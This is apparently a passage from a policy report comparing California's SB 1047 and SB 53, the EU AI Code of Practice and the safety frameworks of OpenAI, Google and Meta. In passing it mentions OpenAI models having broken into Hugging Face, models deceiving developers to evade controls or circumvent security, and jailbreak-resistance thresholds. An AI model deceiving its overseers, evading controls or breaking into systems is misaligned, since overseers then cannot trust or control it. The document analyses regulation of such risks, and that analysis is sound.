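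Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. An analysis by the California State Assembly quotes his complaint that it was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not veto the bill for OpenAI's main reason, and thought a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report led to SB 53, a narrower transparency bill.

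### From one bill to all state laws

In 2025 the companies went from opposing one bill to asking for pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. In March 2025, after the Trump administration invited proposals for an AI Action Plan, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would share knowledge and access with the federal government in return for relief from state AI bills, of which it counted 781. Google asked the administration to support pre-emption of state laws that affect frontier models. The New York Times reported that month that Meta had also asked the administration to block state AI laws.

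The case for pre-emption is that a model is the same product in every state, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for the whole country. The case against it depends on whether Congress replaces state laws with a national standard or only blocks them, which may leave no binding rule at all. The Senate rejected the second approach in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

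OpenAI's March proposal was closer to the second option than Kwon's letter had been. In 2024 the company wanted federal regulation instead of a state law, but the March proposal offered a voluntary arrangement to replace many state laws.

OpenAI took a similar approach in California on 12 August 2025, when it asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI had done both. It argued that its proposal would avoid duplication, and warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow American companies while Chinese competitors ignored the rules.

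Recognising the EU code is a reasonable way to avoid duplication, since the code is tied to a law with its own enforcement. OpenAI's federal agreement, by contrast, was voluntary, and OpenAI described it as a commitment to work with the government on evaluating abilities related to national security. Such testing is useful, but it does not give the public a framework to read or protect an employee who reports a danger. If California had accepted the proposal, a company could have met a legal duty through a voluntary agreement that did not cover the same requirements. This is the clearest case of OpenAI offering voluntary measures in place of law, although here too it relied on an agreement with government, not on the Preparedness Framework.

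Wiener, who had by then written SB 53, said in an interview, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, that he had little faith that the federal government would pass meaningful AI safety rules. In August 2025, Meta announced a political action committee to support candidates in California who favoured lighter regulation of AI.

### OpenAI's requests in 2026

OpenAI's approach to state law changed in 2026. Its June blueprint for federal legislation proposed building on state laws. In August, while rewriting its own framework, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

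On 9 September Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, called on Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. The list is set out by Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, and much of it resembles SB 1047:

| | SB 1047 (2024) | OpenAI's request (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above a set cost and amount of computing power | Rules based on what a model can do |
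| Outside checks | A yearly independent audit | Common protocols for testing and independent assessment |
| Incidents | A report to the Attorney General within 72 hours | Clear reporting rules, and prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls |
| Before release | A risk assessment, and no release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Mandatory alignment evaluations that control whether a model can be deployed |
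| Lawmaker | California | Congress |

OpenAI also asked for mandatory monitoring for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. SB 1047 did not explicitly require such monitoring.

Lehane's request was partly consistent with Kwon's letter, because OpenAI had said in 2024 that it wanted federal regulation. The main change was in what OpenAI would accept from the states. On the same day, it backed four California bills. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* describes them as a framework for independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, protections for children who use companion chatbots, and a duty for models to follow federal screening standards against biological threats. Kwon had argued that biological risks were best left to federal agencies. The biological screening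 bill is partly consistent with that argument because California would be enforcing a federal standard, but it still gives a state a role.

OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which states build a de facto national baseline that Congress can later write into federal law. State laws would then prepare the way for a federal one, whereas Kwon had treated them as an obstacle. A company's own practice can come before the state law, as with the chatbot bill. In a letter supporting it, OpenAI (2026) told Newsom that the bill built on youth safety measures the company had long advanced through its products.

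A week after Lehane's request, OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bill from members of both parties in Congress under which independent auditors would have to examine the models of the largest AI companies. It was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

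Stanciuc was sceptical of the September request. She wrote that a company that asks for regulation is usually asking "to be regulated in a particular way", and she linked the items on OpenAI's list to well-resourced developers. A company with billions in revenue will hardly notice the costs of audits and constant monitoring, but they might put a new competitor out of business. OpenAI had made the same point in its 2025 letter to Newsom: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

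How far this criticism applies depends on whom the rules cover. The FRONTIER Act's audit requirement is for the largest companies, so it would put little direct burden on a start-up. SB 1047 would not have applied to a small company until it spent $100 million on training, however capable its model was. A law based only on capability would be riskier for small developers, because a small team that built a dangerous model cheaply would face the same duties as OpenAI. That could protect OpenAI from competition, but it would also address Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that a small model can be as dangerous as a large one.

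## When the law requires a framework

SB 53, the narrower California bill that followed Newsom's veto, has required the largest developers to publish a framework since January 2026, and it lets the state sue a developer that does not follow its own framework. The European Union's requirement is less direct. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced models to control severe risks, and they can show that they do so by signing a code of practice that calls for a framework. Under both regimes, the company decides how capable a model has to be before extra safeguards apply.

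### SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as SB 1047. Most of its duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company that trains such a model must publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but does not need a framework.

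A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten matters, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects models against theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks of using its models internally, normally every three months.

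These requirements are meant to prevent "catastrophic risk", which the legislature defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

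But the law lets the developer decide which abilities could create such a risk and which safeguards are enough. It sets no level of risk at which a release becomes illegal, and it requires no audit. A developer only has to describe how it uses outside evaluators, so one that seldom uses them could probably comply by saying so.

SB 53 is stricter than OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's voluntary frameworks in one respect. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't discount a danger because a competitor's model gives out the same information. Both companies' frameworks leave them some room to do that.

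Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, that can count even if nobody is hurt. But the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so a similar break-in would probably be reportable only if it involved this kind of deception.

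In August 2025 OpenAI asked California to accept a federal safety agreement or the EU code in place of state requirements. The legislature granted much less, letting the state accept a substantially equivalent or stricter federal standard in place of its own incident reporting rules but allowing no substitute for the duty to have a framework.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. A developer violates the law if it fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. It also violates the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger or a violation.

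### The EU code

The EU regime covers more models than California's. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, and to others that the European Commission designates as comparably risky, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Because the AI Act is vague about how developers should control the risks, independent experts drafted a more detailed code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool that developers can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act.

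The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company that signs it to define measurable tiers of risk for each kind of danger. The tiers must be based on what a model can do, and at least one must be higher than the current model has reached. The company must justify its tiers, estimate when its models will reach the next one, and add a safety margin in case its tests have missed something. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, and it may continue developing or release the model only if it is.

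Here too the company sets its own limit on acceptable risk, but it has to justify that limit to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Office receives the full framework and a detailed report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report includes the company's reasons for release, all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The public may see only a summary, from which the company can remove commercially sensitive details. In California, by contrast, anyone can read the framework, but no authority examines the test results in this depth.

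The EU's incident rules are also wider. Signatories have two days to report that a model was involved in seriously disrupting critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The theft of a model counts as a breach even if nobody is injured.

### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI signed the code, and its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 serves both regimes. When OpenAI published it, the company said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Comparing the two documents only partly supports OpenAI's claim that its own policy goes beyond the law.

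The thresholds are much the same. In the OpenAI compliance document, Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons matches the old High threshold, including the comparison with the tools of 2021, and Tier 3 matches the Critical threshold. The cyber tiers follow the same pattern.

The compliance document sets a much lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while the Preparedness Framework covers risks of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A plausible attack that would kill 200 people is therefore covered by the compliance document but not by the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's summary of the legal threshold omits the serious injuries that the statute also counts, although OpenAI gives the figure only as an example of severe harm.

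The compliance document also brings back manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. The EU code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that every signatory must assess, and it requires measurable tiers for each of them. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", argues that monitoring after release works better than testing before it, and sets no tiers. The missing tiers look like a gap, but the published document is only a summary for EU purposes, and the version the AI Office receives may contain more.

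The Preparedness Framework goes further in other respects. It applies regardless of how much computing power went into a model, so it can cover a dangerous model too small for either law. It also sets definite consequences for reaching its thresholds, including a promise to halt development at Critical. In the compliance document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it does not explicitly promise to halt development when a model reaches Tier 3.

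This division affects what California can enforce. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow the document it has named as its framework, but the promise to halt, which was at issue in the Astra case, is in the other document. The Attorney General might argue that the two should be read together, since OpenAI writes that they "together describe OpenAI's practices". The ban on misleading statements could also apply, because it covers everything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk. But OpenAI could probably drop the promise to halt without breaking SB 53, as long as it was honest about doing so.

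Nolan, in *OpenAI Mapped Its Safety Stack to the Law*, warned that a company could use such a structure "to hide", keeping its ambitious language in a voluntary policy and only the legal minimum in the binding one. Anthropic has a similar pair of documents. The arrangement has some merit, because a company that faces penalties for every broken promise may stop making ambitious ones. But the public can't judge how far to rely on a promise without knowing which document it is in.

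### Google and Meta

Google signed the EU code with reservations. Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI code of practice* reported that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, hoped the code would promote Europeans' access to "secure, first-rate AI tools". He also wrote that prompt deployment could add 8% a year to Europe's economy by 2034, according to TechFinitive's *Google signs EU AI code despite concerns*. Euronews (2025) quoted his concerns about departures from EU copyright law, "steps that slow approvals" and requirements that expose trade secrets. The copyright concern is unrelated to frontier safety. The other two could apply to the reports on each model, although the code lets companies keep trade secrets out of what they publish.

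According to Nolan, Google had not published a separate compliance document when OpenAI's appeared. Google's framework under SB 53 is therefore most likely the Frontier Safety Framework itself, and the legal vocabulary that Google added in version 3.1 is consistent with this. If so, California can enforce the promises Google makes in it, and Google's choice of "aim" over "will" has legal consequences.

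Meta refused to sign the EU code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", Kroet (2025) reported. The heads of leading European companies also disliked the rules and had called for a two-year pause in applying the Act and the code, as Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) noted.

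Kaplan had a point about uncertainty, since the code itself states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The code also contains many details that are not in the Act, such as the five random samples, but a code of this kind is meant to supply detail. Refusing to sign does not free Meta from the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a developer that does not sign must "demonstrate compliance through other means", and ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* reported that it may face more scrutiny. Meta therefore has to persuade the AI Office without the template its rivals use. It could have signed the safety chapter alone, as Elon Musk's xAI did.

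Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* could supply part of that evidence. It has risk thresholds, and Meta promises a public report on each frontier model it releases. But its three risk areas are chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control, so Meta would need to address manipulation separately.

The same document is probably Meta's framework for SB 53. Its introduction mentions no statute, but other parts of the document follow the law closely. Meta plans to give "relevant authorities" summaries of the risks from internal use, which matches the reports that California requires. It also plans a channel for employees to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", a phrase that also appears in SB 53. But California's definition includes nuclear and radiological weapons, which are not among Meta's three areas.

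| | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own policy | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework | Advanced AI Scaling Framework |
| Framework for SB 53 | Frontier Governance Framework | Probably the Frontier Safety Framework | Probably the Advanced AI Scaling Framework |
| EU code | Signed | Signed, with reservations | Refused |
| How it shows compliance with the EU AI Act | Through the code | Through the code | By other means |

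### A release without the promised safeguards

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue promises in its framework not to release a model able to help a novice make a known biological weapon until it has a working system for monitoring users. Its tests show that a new model has this ability, but the developer releases the model before the monitoring system is ready.

A developer that breaks a promise in a purely voluntary framework might lose customers or staff, but the state could act only under general laws, such as those against deceiving customers or investors. Outsiders might never learn of the broken promise, because the developer does not have to publish its test results.

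Under SB 53, the developer has violated the law by not following its own framework. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results by the time it releases the model, so it must either disclose the problem or risk a second violation by misleading the public. The law protects an employee who works on these risks and reports the problem to the Attorney General. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of this developer's annual revenue. SB 53 does not let the state block the release or recall the model, and the developer does not have to file an incident report merely because the model crossed a threshold.

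The developer could also weaken its framework before the release. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish and justify a material change, so the model could come out before the public saw the new text. The Attorney General might well contest this, but the law does not clearly rule it out.

In the EU, a developer that had signed the code would have broken its commitment to implement its framework. It would also have to explain to the AI Office in detail why the risk was acceptable, which would be hard to do truthfully without the monitoring. Breaking the code does not automatically breach the AI Act, but the developer would lose its easiest way of showing that it complied.

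If the Commission found a breach of the Act, it could order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It could also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover ($600 million in this case) or €15 million, whichever is higher. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that companies that sign the code can expect smaller fines and less scrutiny. Meta, which did not sign, would face the same duties under the Act and would have to defend the release in its own way.

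### Whether companies are writing their own rules

Critics can fairly object that such a law lets companies write their own rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. An analysis by the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch".

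A legal duty to keep their own promises also gives companies a reason to make vague ones. In its compliance document, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which it can satisfy whether or not it consults anyone. A company that promised an outside test of every model would be taking a legal risk that OpenAI has avoided.

In the findings at the start of SB 53, the legislature wrote that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Under the law, a company can't quietly drop its framework, has to justify material changes in public, and can face a penalty for ignoring it. The law also gives all the companies the same definition of catastrophic risk, so outsiders can compare what each one treats as dangerous.

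The part of this reply about enforcement is convincing wherever a company has promised something specific, but comparing frameworks is harder. Meta gives an unusually concrete illustration of its standard for releasing a model with dangerous biological abilities. On a test of requests that could help someone develop biological weapons, the model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when people use typical tricks to get round its safeguards. A model could therefore meet these figures while giving unsafe answers to up to 60% of the requests that use such tricks. Meta may set a higher bar for more capable models, but because it published the numbers, anyone can argue that they are too low.

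It is much harder to tell whether Meta's standard is lower than OpenAI's. The refusal rate OpenAI published for Astra comes from a different test on a different subject, cyberattacks, and is not a minimum for release. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code's safety chapter requires the two companies to use the same test.
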